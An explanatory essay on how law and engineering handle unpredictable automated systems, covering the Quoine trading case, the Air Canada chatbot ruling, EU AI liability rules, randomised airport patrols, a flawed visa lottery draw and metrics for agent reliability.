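| Blame for taking an unreasonable risk | What kinds of harm could follow, and roughly how likely they were |
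| Active responsibility for preventing harm | What kinds of harm need preventing |
| Answering to the people harmed | Nothing about the case, if the harm was of a known kind |
| Public accountability | Nothing, but officials need records and have to understand how they reached the decision |
| Paying compensation without fault | Often nothing |

Matthias's argument works only for the first row of the table. The lift's manufacturer did not knowingly strand the executive, and some legal claims depend on what a person knew when a program acted. Most complaints after an accident belong in the later rows, which do not require anyone to have predicted the particular case. For those complaints, unpredictable behaviour is not an excuse in itself, although an unforeseeable kind of harm may be.

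The second row can discourage companies from looking for risks. If a court is easily persuaded that a manufacturer could not have known about a risk, the manufacturer may prefer not to test its lifts too thoroughly. This is a good reason to adopt the stricter test that Zhou and colleagues propose. Under that test, the manufacturer would have to show that no diligent method would have predicted the harm. It would at least have to produce its tests, its estimate of the longest waits and its reasons for not limiting them, all of which a safety engineer would have asked for before the lifts went into service.

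## A trading program, an airline chatbot and European liability law

From December 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union will face a test close to the one that Zhou and colleagues propose. If a defective product injures someone, the company will not be able to defend itself by showing that its own engineers were unaware of the danger. Courts elsewhere have already decided how much a person must have foreseen about a program that acted for them. One careful judgment concerns a program that sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market price.

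### Thirteen trades in one night

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a dispute over trades on an exchange run by Quoine, where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker, so its own program kept offering to buy and sell to ensure that customers always had someone to trade with. The dispute began on 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days, the orders already on the exchange dwindled.

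B2C2, an English trading firm, ran a program on the same exchange, and its director Maxime Boonen had designed nearly all of it. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange, so it would have stopped if the exchange had no orders. To keep it running in that case, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

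Some of Quoine's customers were trading with borrowed ether. The exchange continually checked whether they could repay it, using the prices of current orders. By 19 April so few orders remained that the exchange wrongly classed two customers as unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The cheapest offers were B2C2's, at 10 bitcoin per ether or slightly less. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

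Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's own terms made a completed order irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was that the trades were based on a mistake. A bad bargain is normally binding, but a court can set a contract aside if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew it. For example, if a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, and a buyer notices the error and accepts, the buyer can't hold him to that price. In Singapore, a court can also set the contract aside if the buyer didn't notice the error but should have, provided he behaved unconscionably.

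This rule assumes that the buyer had something in mind when he made the contract. Neither Boonen nor the two customers knew that the trades were taking place.

### Looking into the programmer's mind

The trial judge solved this problem by turning to the programmer. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes him as saying that deterministic programs "have no mind of their own" and comparing them to a blender that saves a cook some work. To find out why a blender is running, we ask the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. The person who switches on trading software may know nothing about its prices, so we have to ask the programmer.

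Four of the five appeal judges agreed. Because a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do, they traced the trades back to what Boonen knew. They added that a court should consider everything he learned up to the time of the contract. Otherwise a trader could discover that his program was profiting from other people's errors, leave it running, and plead that he had written it innocently.

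The legal scholars Low and Mik had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that somebody else will make in the future. The majority replied that the law is concerned with the type of mistake, not the particular one. The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept his price, and whether he set out to exploit such people. The rule can therefore apply to a programmer who could predict only the type of mistake.

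The evidence cleared Boonen. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders and that his program would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept, and he had not considered customers who trade with borrowed money. His main aims were to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. He had also lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, for reasons the trial judge found legitimate. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

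The majority's reasoning is not fully consistent. They said that Boonen did not need to foresee the details, but they excused him partly because he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the fault in Quoine's program to the final trades. That standard requires case-level prediction. The class-level question of why anyone would pay 250 times the market price, except by mistake, is much simpler. Boonen answered that markets sometimes do things nobody can understand. The trial judge believed him but called this the most troubling part of the case.

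The decision also rested on a ground other than Boonen's knowledge. The majority thought the customers had made no mistake about the terms of the trades, since both programs had worked as intended. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down.

### The email at 6.15 in the morning

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought it artificial to judge a trade in April 2017 by what a programmer had in mind months earlier. Under the majority's approach, Quoine could win only if Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, which was impossible, or had believed that every conceivable trade at that price would be a mistake. A court would have to ignore the state of the market that night, which is usually the best evidence that somebody has made a mistake.

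Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances. Boonen had already answered that question when he saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6.15 under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and argued that people who use them do not agree to be bound by whatever an obvious malfunction produces. He pointed out that the same thing could have happened without any carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

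His test requires no prediction, because it relies on people's ability to recognise an error once they see it. It also seems fairer in this case, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall and nobody suggested that cancelling the trades would hurt anyone else.

The majority's best reply was that both sides had chosen to trade without anyone checking the terms first, and had not reserved the right to check them afterwards. Traders can plan around a rule that completed trades are final, but if a court may later decide that a price was too strange, they cannot be sure which trades will stand. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted this kind of predictability from the law, but here it is unjust to the two customers.

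A month before the trades, Quoine posted a notice on its website saying that it might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". Quoine did not draw its customers' attention to the notice sufficiently, so it never became part of the contract. If it had, it would probably have settled the dispute in Quoine's favour. An exchange that wants to undo absurd trades can announce the rule properly, so that everyone knows in advance what will happen when a program makes one.

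### If the program had learned its price

The majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

It is unclear which programs he had in mind, because the court's description of B2C2's software conflates two ideas. The court gave the usual definition of a deterministic program, then said that such a program does just what its programmer set it to do and cannot develop its own responses. The networks in ACAS Xu fit the first description but not really the second. They always give the same advice in the same encounter, but no programmer chose that advice, so asking the programmers what they had in mind would tell a court very little about it.

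If B2C2's program had learned by trial and error that asking enormous prices is profitable when an exchange is nearly empty, nobody would have typed in the figure of 10 bitcoin. A court could still ask whether the people who trained the program knew that it might learn to profit from other people's mistakes, whether they did anything to prevent it, and whether they later saw it happening and let the program carry on. The majority's rule about knowledge acquired after programming is therefore likely to matter more for learning systems than for B2C2's actual program.

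Mance's test has the considerable advantage that it would apply unchanged to a learning program, because it does not depend on how the program arrived at its price. But it works only for errors that people recognise at a glance, so a learning program that overcharged everyone by 2% would pass.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. This was false. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow requests after travel.

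Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to refund the difference.

Moffatt then took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

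The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on a page one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, or trust that page more than the chatbot. A third defence, based on the airline's contract terms, failed because the airline did not produce the terms.

To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all of this and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay 812.02 dollars.

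The tribunal never asked whether anyone at Air Canada could have predicted that sentence. Negligence law requires only reasonable care against foreseeable kinds of harm. Any airline can expect that a customer service tool will sometimes get a fare rule wrong, and that a customer who relies on the mistake will lose money. Air Canada therefore had to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, just as it would have to train its telephone staff.

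The tribunal did not examine how careful the airline had been, because the airline offered no evidence about this and did not even say what sort of chatbot it used. The airline would have had a serious defence if it had shown that it tested the chatbot on 10,000 questions about fares, corrected every error it found, and checked a sample of real conversations each week. A tribunal that rejected that defence would in effect be making the airline guarantee every answer, instead of asking whether it had been careless.

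We can therefore learn less about unpredictable AI from the decision than its fame suggests. Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to 5,000 dollars. The tribunal decided the case from documents, and an employee spoke for the airline. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats the decision as a small step on from earlier ones about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and the result is likely to last because the tribunal needed no new theory of machines to hold a company to what it tells its customers.

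### Duties before anyone is hurt

Under negligence law, a company has to work out what reasonable care involves, and a court decides afterwards whether it was right. The EU's AI Act of 2024 specifies in advance some of what that care involves for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

Article 9 requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its system and to reduce them. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically while it runs. Article 14 requires human oversight, which includes ensuring that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life.

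So the Act divides predictability among several duties. A provider needs class-level prediction to list the risks under Article 9 and must know the system's error rates to satisfy Article 15. The logs help people find out what the system did when prediction failed. None of the four articles requires anyone to foresee each output.

An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave companies more time to meet the duties for high-risk AI. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

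The Act is mainly a matter between companies and regulators. Someone whom a high-risk system injures has to look elsewhere for compensation.

### Liability without fault

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries their defective products cause. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old law and explicitly extends this liability to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It leaves out free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business.

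The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by printing a long list of warnings. The standard must also allow for predictable misuse, and the European Union gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Uber's operator in Tempe and the Tesla driver who reached for his phone would both fit that description.

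Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

This is almost exactly the opposite of what Matthias concluded about the learning lift. Under the directive, the maker bears the cost of what the lift learns because it chose to sell a lift that learns. Being liable under the directive does not mean deserving blame, so Matthias could consistently accept the directive. Its justification is that somebody has to bear the risks of modern technology, and manufacturers should do so when their products are defective.

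Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. That defence makes sense for a ladder that has weathered for years, but it would also have protected the maker of any machine that became dangerous by learning after it was sold. Manufacturers can no longer use it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. They keep that control as long as they can still send updates to the product.

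A machine that keeps learning can legally become a new product. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on sale, but the ten years start again if continued learning changes the product substantially. Similarly, a software update restarts the count of miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

### What the manufacturer has to hand over

Strict liability would do little for victims if they still had to explain how a neural network went wrong. Once someone makes a plausible claim, a court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the manufacturer to compile new documents from information it already has and present them in a form an ordinary person can understand. The court must keep the request proportionate and can take steps to protect trade secrets.

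If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that sort of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The safety rules include any legal duty to equip a product with logging, so if a company leaves out the logs that Article 12 of the AI Act requires, a court may presume that its product was defective.

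Another presumption covers technically difficult cases, and the European Union gives machine learning as an example. If a victim finds it excessively difficult, even after disclosure, to prove that the system was defective or that the defect caused the injury, he has to show only that this is likely. He does not have to explain how the system works or which of its features make it hard to explain. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence.

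The manufacturer's final defence again depends on foreseeability. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company's own engineers knew. A company that can still update its product therefore has to keep up with research published after the sale.

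How much this defence helps AI makers depends on what a court counts as the defect. If it is that one network confuses a certain kind of wheelchair with a shopping trolley, the company might argue that no known test would have found it. But a court could instead decide that the defect is the product's reliance on a network whose occasional gross errors nothing else in the machine can stop, and engineers in the field have known about that problem for years. The second reading better fits the preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour, but courts have not yet chosen between them.

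Member states may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and they may introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under such laws, a manufacturer could be liable for a defect that nobody could have found.

Member states have to make the directive national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on sale from that day, and products sold before then stay under the 1985 rules. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

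### The claims that strict liability leaves out

The directive would not have helped anyone in the two court cases. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, and companies cannot claim under it. Moffatt, Quoine's customers and the woman whose rent payment bounced because of the bank's fraud filter all lost only money.

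For such losses, people have to rely on contracts, special laws such as those against discrimination, or proof that somebody was at fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make claims based on fault easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In 2025, the Commission decided to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

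As a result, someone doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless if a program damages her bicycle, but she may well have to if it wrongly refuses her a mortgage. This is an odd distinction, because the refusal costs her far more and the program's workings are just as obscure to her.

### A fall in Dublin

Suppose that in 2029 an 80-year-old man in Dublin buys a robot that helps him out of bed. It learns from each lift how to get him up more quickly, and the manufacturer sends it regular updates. After five months, the robot lets go half a second too early, and he falls and breaks his hip. Nobody at the company had imagined that it would learn to do this.

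| Rule | Does it help the company that nobody foresaw the early release? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge, the strictest test in *Quoine*, if a court applied it to injuries | Yes, usually | Whether the programmers knew of the danger, or learned of it later and did nothing |
| Negligence | No, because a fall is the obvious risk of lifting someone | Whether a careful company would have prevented it, for example by fixing a minimum holding time |
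| Product Liability Directive | No, unless nobody anywhere could have discovered the defect | Whether the robot was as safe as the public is entitled to expect |
| AI Act, if the robot counts as high-risk | No, if a proper search for risks would have found it | Whether the company did what the Act requires; the man gets no compensation under the Act itself |

If the company had tested the robot in 100,000 lifts and set a sensible holding time that failed for some obscure reason, the man would probably lose a negligence claim. He would have a better chance under the directive, since a robot that drops its owner looks like an obvious malfunction. But the company could reply that no lifting device is perfect and that nurses drop patients too. A court would then have to decide how often a robot may drop people before it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under strict liability,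 the man would not have to show what anyone foresaw, but the failure rate may still matter.

Suppose the robot kept no record of its movements. In a negligence claim, this mostly hurts the man, who has to prove that the company was careless and has little evidence to prove it with. A court may hold the missing evidence against the company, as the Canadian tribunal did when Air Canada failed to show what the reduced fare would have been, but it does not have to. Under the directive, if the law required the robot to have a log, the court would presume that the robot was defective unless the company proved otherwise. A company that expects only negligence claims may therefore be tempted to record as little as possible. One that expects claims under the directive has good reason to keep the log, because without it the company may be unable to show that its robot was safe.

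## Airport patrols and a visa lottery: unpredictable on purpose

The pedestrian in Tempe, Quoine's customers and the man with the lifting robot would all have been better off if someone had foreseen what a machine was about to do. Airport police and the officials who run lotteries worry instead about being too predictable. Smugglers will go somewhere else if they know where the police will be, and an official who can tell which lottery entries will win can sell those entries.

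### One patrol and two terminals

Police at Los Angeles International Airport can't watch all its roads and terminals at once. They used to alternate their checkpoints, so anyone who observed them for long enough could learn the pattern. People are also bad at inventing random schedules, so the police turned to researchers at the University of Southern California. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting program, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). In August 2007 it began choosing checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November it began choosing terminals for dog patrols.

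ARMOR treats security as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing a response. The police move first by committing to probabilities, such as guarding a certain terminal on 75% of days. An attacker can work these out by watching the airport for a few months, but he still won't know where the patrol will be on a given day.

Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals. A successful attack would do 3 units of damage at the large terminal and 1 at the small one, and the patrol stops any attack on the terminal it is guarding. If the patrol guards the large terminal with probability *p*, an attack there does 3(1 − *p*) units of damage on average, because it succeeds only when the patrol is away. An attack on the small terminal does *p* units on average. The attacker chooses the terminal with the higher expected damage. Raising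 *p* lowers the expected damage at the large terminal and raises it at the small one, so the police do best when the two are equal. Solving 3(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 0.75, and the expected damage is then 0.75 units at either terminal.

| How the patrol chooses | The attacker's best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the large terminal | Attack the small one | 1 |
| A coin toss each day | Attack the large one | 1.5 |
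| Large terminal for three days, small one on the fourth, in rotation | Attack the large one on the fourth day | 3 |
| Large terminal with probability 0.75 each day | Attack either | 0.75 |
| The same, but an insider leaks each day's choice | Wait until the patrol is at the small one, then attack the large one | 3 |

The coin toss is worse than no randomness, because it leaves the large terminal unguarded half the time. The rotation guards the large terminal as often as the best policy does, but the attacker can predict each day's choice by counting the days. The police can publish the 75% figure as long as they hide each day's choice, because the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows the figure. They might still prefer not to publish it, because a badly informed attacker could learn from it which terminal they value most.

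The real game is larger and accounts for heavy traffic, which makes a checkpoint less likely to catch someone, and for the publicity an attacker may gain even if the police catch him. The police don't know whether they face a petty criminal or a well-funded terrorist, so ARMOR weights each type of attacker by how likely it is. For the dog patrols, ARMOR compared up to 784 ways of placing the dogs in eight terminals. It calculates the best probabilities and then uses them to draw a schedule at random. Officers with specific intelligence can force or forbid a checkpoint, but the program warns them if they override a choice with a very high or very low probability, because frequent changes would mean the schedule no longer follows the calculated probabilities.

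### What the evaluation found

In simulations by Pita and colleagues, ARMOR scored better with three dog units than a schedule that treated all terminals alike did with six. On one Friday, ARMOR scored 1.37 and the other schedule scored −1.47. This comparison is limited because the scores come from the same model that ARMOR uses to choose its schedule. If the police had misjudged what a terminal is worth or how attackers choose, both the schedule and its score would be wrong. Pita and colleagues tested one such assumption, the mix of two types of attacker, and found that the best probabilities for the checkpoints changed only when one type was almost certain.

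The evidence from the airport itself is thin. The researchers followed one shift for two weeks, and the police used one checkpoint about 5% of the time in the first week and 24% in the second, which would have made it hard for an observer to learn a pattern. Officers made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car, and a police chief told Congress that the airport had become safer. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, and they give no figures for arrests at the old alternating checkpoints. Attacks on airports are also so rare that a year without one proves little.

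The case for randomising does not depend on those figures, because anyone who notices the four-step rotation in the table can predict what comes next. According to an abstract at NCJRS, a US government reference service on criminal justice, predictability can become "an enemy of security systems". Anyone who lists predictability under security therefore has to specify who should be able to predict the system.

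Randomising also makes it harder to notice the kind of tampering that Fjeld and colleagues expected predictable behaviour to reveal. If an officer takes a bribe to move the patrol on one day, the total for the year will look normal.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a general problem with randomness. A dishonest official can choose a result and pass it off as luck, because an honest draw could have produced the same result. The paper shows how to prevent this in the US Diversity Visa lottery, which had already gone wrong in a simpler way.

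### A lottery that forgot to shuffle

The lottery gives people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States a chance to apply for one of about 50,000 permanent visas a year. The law requires the government to issue these visas "strictly in a random order". Under the State Department's regulations, a computer numbers the entries from each region, ranks them at random and selects from the top of the ranking. For the 2012 lottery, the department accepted entries online for 30 days from 5 October 2010. It received over 19 million entries according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2011), but almost 15 million according to the D.C. Circuit's 2012 decision in the same case.

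The department put the results online on 1 May 2011, and people soon complained that nearly all the winners had entered on the first two days. It closed the website on 5 May. By then, 22,316 people had learned that they had won, and some had quit their jobs, sold land or married so that a partner could come too. On 13 May the department declared the results void.

A new program had skipped the random ranking. It selected entries in the order they were stored, which was mostly the order of arrival, so 98% of the winners came from the first two days. The other 2% were selected because the database had left gaps on the hard drives when entries arrived too fast and later filled them with newer entries.

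The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) describes how this happened. In November 2010, managers dropped a commercial statistics program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. One company wrote, tested and ran it. The tests checked each region's quota and the total number of winners, but not whether the order was random. The heads of the Visa Office did not learn of the new program until it had failed.

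Some winners sued to keep their places and lost. Horn Affairs' *Court dismisses DV 2012 lawsuit* (2011) quotes a law firm that still maintained after the ruling that the first draw had chosen people at random. The firm was partly right, because no applicant could have known that entering on 5 October would help, so for applicants the result was as unpredictable as an honest draw. But an insider who noticed the fault could have told friends to enter early. The department had also promised everyone in a region an equal chance, whatever day they entered.

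The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision to void the draw because the regulations required a random ranking and the draw had not produced one. It added that giving the visas back to the first winners would be at least as unfair to the people who had won the second draw, in July 2011.

Accountability in Bovens's sense worked reasonably well here. The department explained the error in sworn statements, judges assessed the explanation, and inspectors investigated. But they could do this only because the error was crude enough to notice. If an official had secretly put 50 friends among the 100,000 winners, nobody would have seen a pattern.

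### How to check a draw that nobody could foresee

Publishing the program would not solve this problem. Kroll and colleagues think the lottery program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. The department can't publish the entries either, because applicants want privacy. Some people already suspect that the US government picks its favourites, and winners may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators.

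Kroll and colleagues want the department to be able to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that it decided every case under the same rules. The department must fix those rules before it knows whom they will affect. Anyone with the rules and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party may control the random numbers.

They rely on two main tools. A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the department adds a long random key to a file and publishes only the SHA-256 string computed from the two together. Nobody can work out the file from the string. When the department later releases the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the string matches. The other tool is a *seed*, a number from which a program calculates all the "random" numbers it needs. This makes the lottery deterministic, because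 the same seed and entries always give the same winners, but nobody can foresee the winners without the seed.

Slightly simplified, a lottery that uses these tools would work like this:

1. Before entries open, the department publishes a commitment to its program. It also picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to that.
2. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to the complete list of entries.
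3. At a public ceremony, someone draws numbered balls. The department then reveals its secret number and combines it with the number on the balls to get the seed.
4. The program ranks the entries using the seed, and the department announces the winners.
5. The department proves that the program and the list it committed to, together with this seed, produce these winners.

Suppose the secret number is 37 and the balls show 85. The sum is 122, and its last two digits give a seed of 22, though a real seed would be much longer. To choose the seed, someone rigging the balls would have to know the secret number, and the department would have to know what the balls will show. If the department could pick its number after the ceremony, it could try all 100 possibilities and keep the one whose winners it liked best. If the list were still open, it could rearrange the entries until a friend won.

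The last step requires a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch. With such a proof, they can find out who is richer without either disclosing her wealth. Anyone could check the department's proof without seeing any applicant's name. If someone challenges the result, a court can order the department to open its commitments and then run the draw again.

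Kroll and colleagues admit that under this scheme the department could still add fake entries and give any winning places to people it favours, and that preventing this is technically difficult. A more basic problem is that the proof shows which program ran, not whether it was any good. The faulty program of 2011 could have passed all five steps, because it would have reproduced the same wrong winners every time. An auditor still has to examine the program, though this fault would have been easy to expose by running the program again with a different seed. Getting the same winners would show that it wasn't shuffling the entries.

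Committing to a program before entries opened might also have prevented the mistake. The managers ordered the new program in November 2010, when people had already been sending in entries for weeks, so an earlier commitment would have required the department to use the old one that year.

None of this can help applicants if the government does not hold a lottery. The National Law Review's *2027 Diversity Visa Lottery Remains on Hold After Ninth Circuit Stay* (2026) reports that registration for the 2027 lottery was still closed on 2 November 2026, while the government appealed against a court order to open it.

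### Is the rule still predictable?

If the department followed these steps and an auditor approved the program, it could explain the rule to a losing applicant, show her that it had applied the same rule to everyone, and prove that nobody had chosen the seed. Nobody could have told her the result beforehand, and if an official had been able to, that official would have had to explain how. So an authority can be fully accountable for outcomes that nobody can predict.

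The same is true of the patrol. If someone attacks the small terminal while the patrol is at the large one, an inquiry can ask the police why they valued the terminals as they did and whether the patrol followed the draw. If the police had published a commitment to each day's choice, the inquiry could also check the second answer, and the attacker would have learned nothing from the commitment.

A defender of predictability can reply that the rule is still predictable in both cases, and this is largely right. The applicant knows that everyone in her region has the same chance, and the police know that the patrol will guard the large terminal on about three days in four. People can therefore make both rate-level and class-level predictions. The 2011 draw was unlawful because the chances were not what the rules required. An authority that could not say what rule it was following would struggle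 to justify anything it did.

But the people affected do not always have to know the rule. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them. Kroll and colleagues would let it keep the rule secret, provided it commits to the rule before the tax returns arrive. A taxpayer who thinks an official has singled her out can then go to court, and the court can open the commitment and check whether the authority followed the rule. The authority still has to answer for the audit and the rule behind it, even though she could predict neither. Secrecy does take away her ability to plan, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted the law to protect, though honest taxpayers have little need to plan for an audit.

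So accountability requires an authority to fix a rule and be able to produce it later, but it doesn't require that people can predict the rule's results. A bank could commit to a neural network for judging loan applications even if nobody at the bank could say how it would treat an unusual applicant. After a complaint, a court could rerun the network and confirm that the bank had used it for every applicant. The bank would still have to justify to the court why it used a network it understood so poorly. Kroll and colleagues regard choosing such a system over one that people can interpret as a design decision in its own right.

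## Measuring how predictable language models and agents are

A bank that commits to a neural network can later prove which network it used, but it cannot say in advance which applicants the network will misjudge. Companies have the same difficulty with language models, which write text one word at a time, and with agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a customer database to carry out tasks. These networks are far too large for proofs like those about ACAS Xu, and nobody can list everything a customer might type. Researchers therefore test the systems and measure how well someone could have predicted the results.

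### Predicting success instead of output

A company that uses an agent needs to know whether the agent's work will be right, but seldom needs to know its exact wording in advance. Zhou and colleagues therefore define predictability in terms of *validity indicators*, which are measurable outcomes such as correctness, safety or response time. A predictor uses a description of the system, the task and the user to estimate the probability of a good outcome. The predictor can be a person, the system itself or a separate program.

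One way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then square the difference between the forecast and the result. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the lowest average cost that any affordable predictor can achieve. With the Brier score, this is

*Q* = min E[(*p̂*(*i*, *s*, *u*) − *v*)²],

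where *i* is the task, *s* the system, *u* the user and *v* the result. The minimum runs over every predictor *p̂* that fits a given budget of data and computing power, so a bigger budget can make the same system more predictable. No budget helps against pure chance. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is always 0.7, which costs 0.21 on average.

Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3, an early language model, tidied up messy data. A small separate program estimated GPT-3's chance of success at each task and rejected any task where that chance was below 1%. Without the program, GPT-3 got 552 of every 1,000 tasks right. The program rejected about 206 of the failures and only 8 of the successes, so GPT-3 got 69% of the remaining tasks right. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better, but obtaining it would have meant paying to run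 GPT-3 first.

Zhou and colleagues want developers to put predictability before performance, because other goals depend on it. People cannot trust a system to the right degree unless they can tell when it will fail. A human supervisor who can't tell which outputs to reject gives only a false sense of security. To keep a system within its *validity envelope*, Zhou and colleagues' term for the conditions where it works, engineers must be able to identify those conditions. Zhou and colleagues also argue that liability depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk.

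The argument is strong for safety and control, but weaker for liability. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false statement whether or not anyone could have predicted it, and the EU's new directive makes manufacturers pay for many failures that their engineers did not foresee. Developers also cannot ignore performance, because complaints software that always picks a wrong department has an unpredictability of zero. Zhou and colleagues accept this and look for a balance between performance and predictability. In a competition between navigation programs, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and they suggest that Juohmaru might be the better choice.

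### Two agents that are right nine times in ten

Suppose a travel company tests two agents on refund requests, and each gets 90% right. Agent A gets every request in a foreign currency wrong, and these make up a tenth of the total. Agent B's mistakes follow no pattern anyone can find.

If the company gives either agent ten requests at random, the chance that all ten come out right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it instead sends the foreign-currency requests to its staff, agent A will get all ten of its requests right. The company can't do this with agent B, because nobody knows which requests it will get wrong. For anyone who looks at the currency, agent A's unpredictability is 0, while agent B's is 0.09 because the best forecast is 0.9 for every request.

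The difference also affects what a customer can ask after a wrong refund. If a manager gave agent A a request in yen, the customer can ask why. Nobody could have picked out the request that agent B would get wrong, but the customer can still ask why the company let agent B pay refunds unsupervised when it knew that one in ten would be wrong.

A less predictable agent can be the better choice if it is more accurate. Suppose agent C makes mistakes at random, but in only one of every 1,000 requests. With agent A, the company would have no errors but would have to pay staff to handle 100 of every 1,000 requests. Using agent C would avoid that expense and result in one error. Agent C is probably the better choice for $40 refunds, but not for doses of a dangerous drug.

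### Twelve measures of reliability

To tell A from B, the travel company would need to run each agent several times on the same requests, but most published tests run an agent only once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure what a single success rate leaves out. Their scheme, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures.

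| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Faulty tools, reformatted data, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
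| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations |

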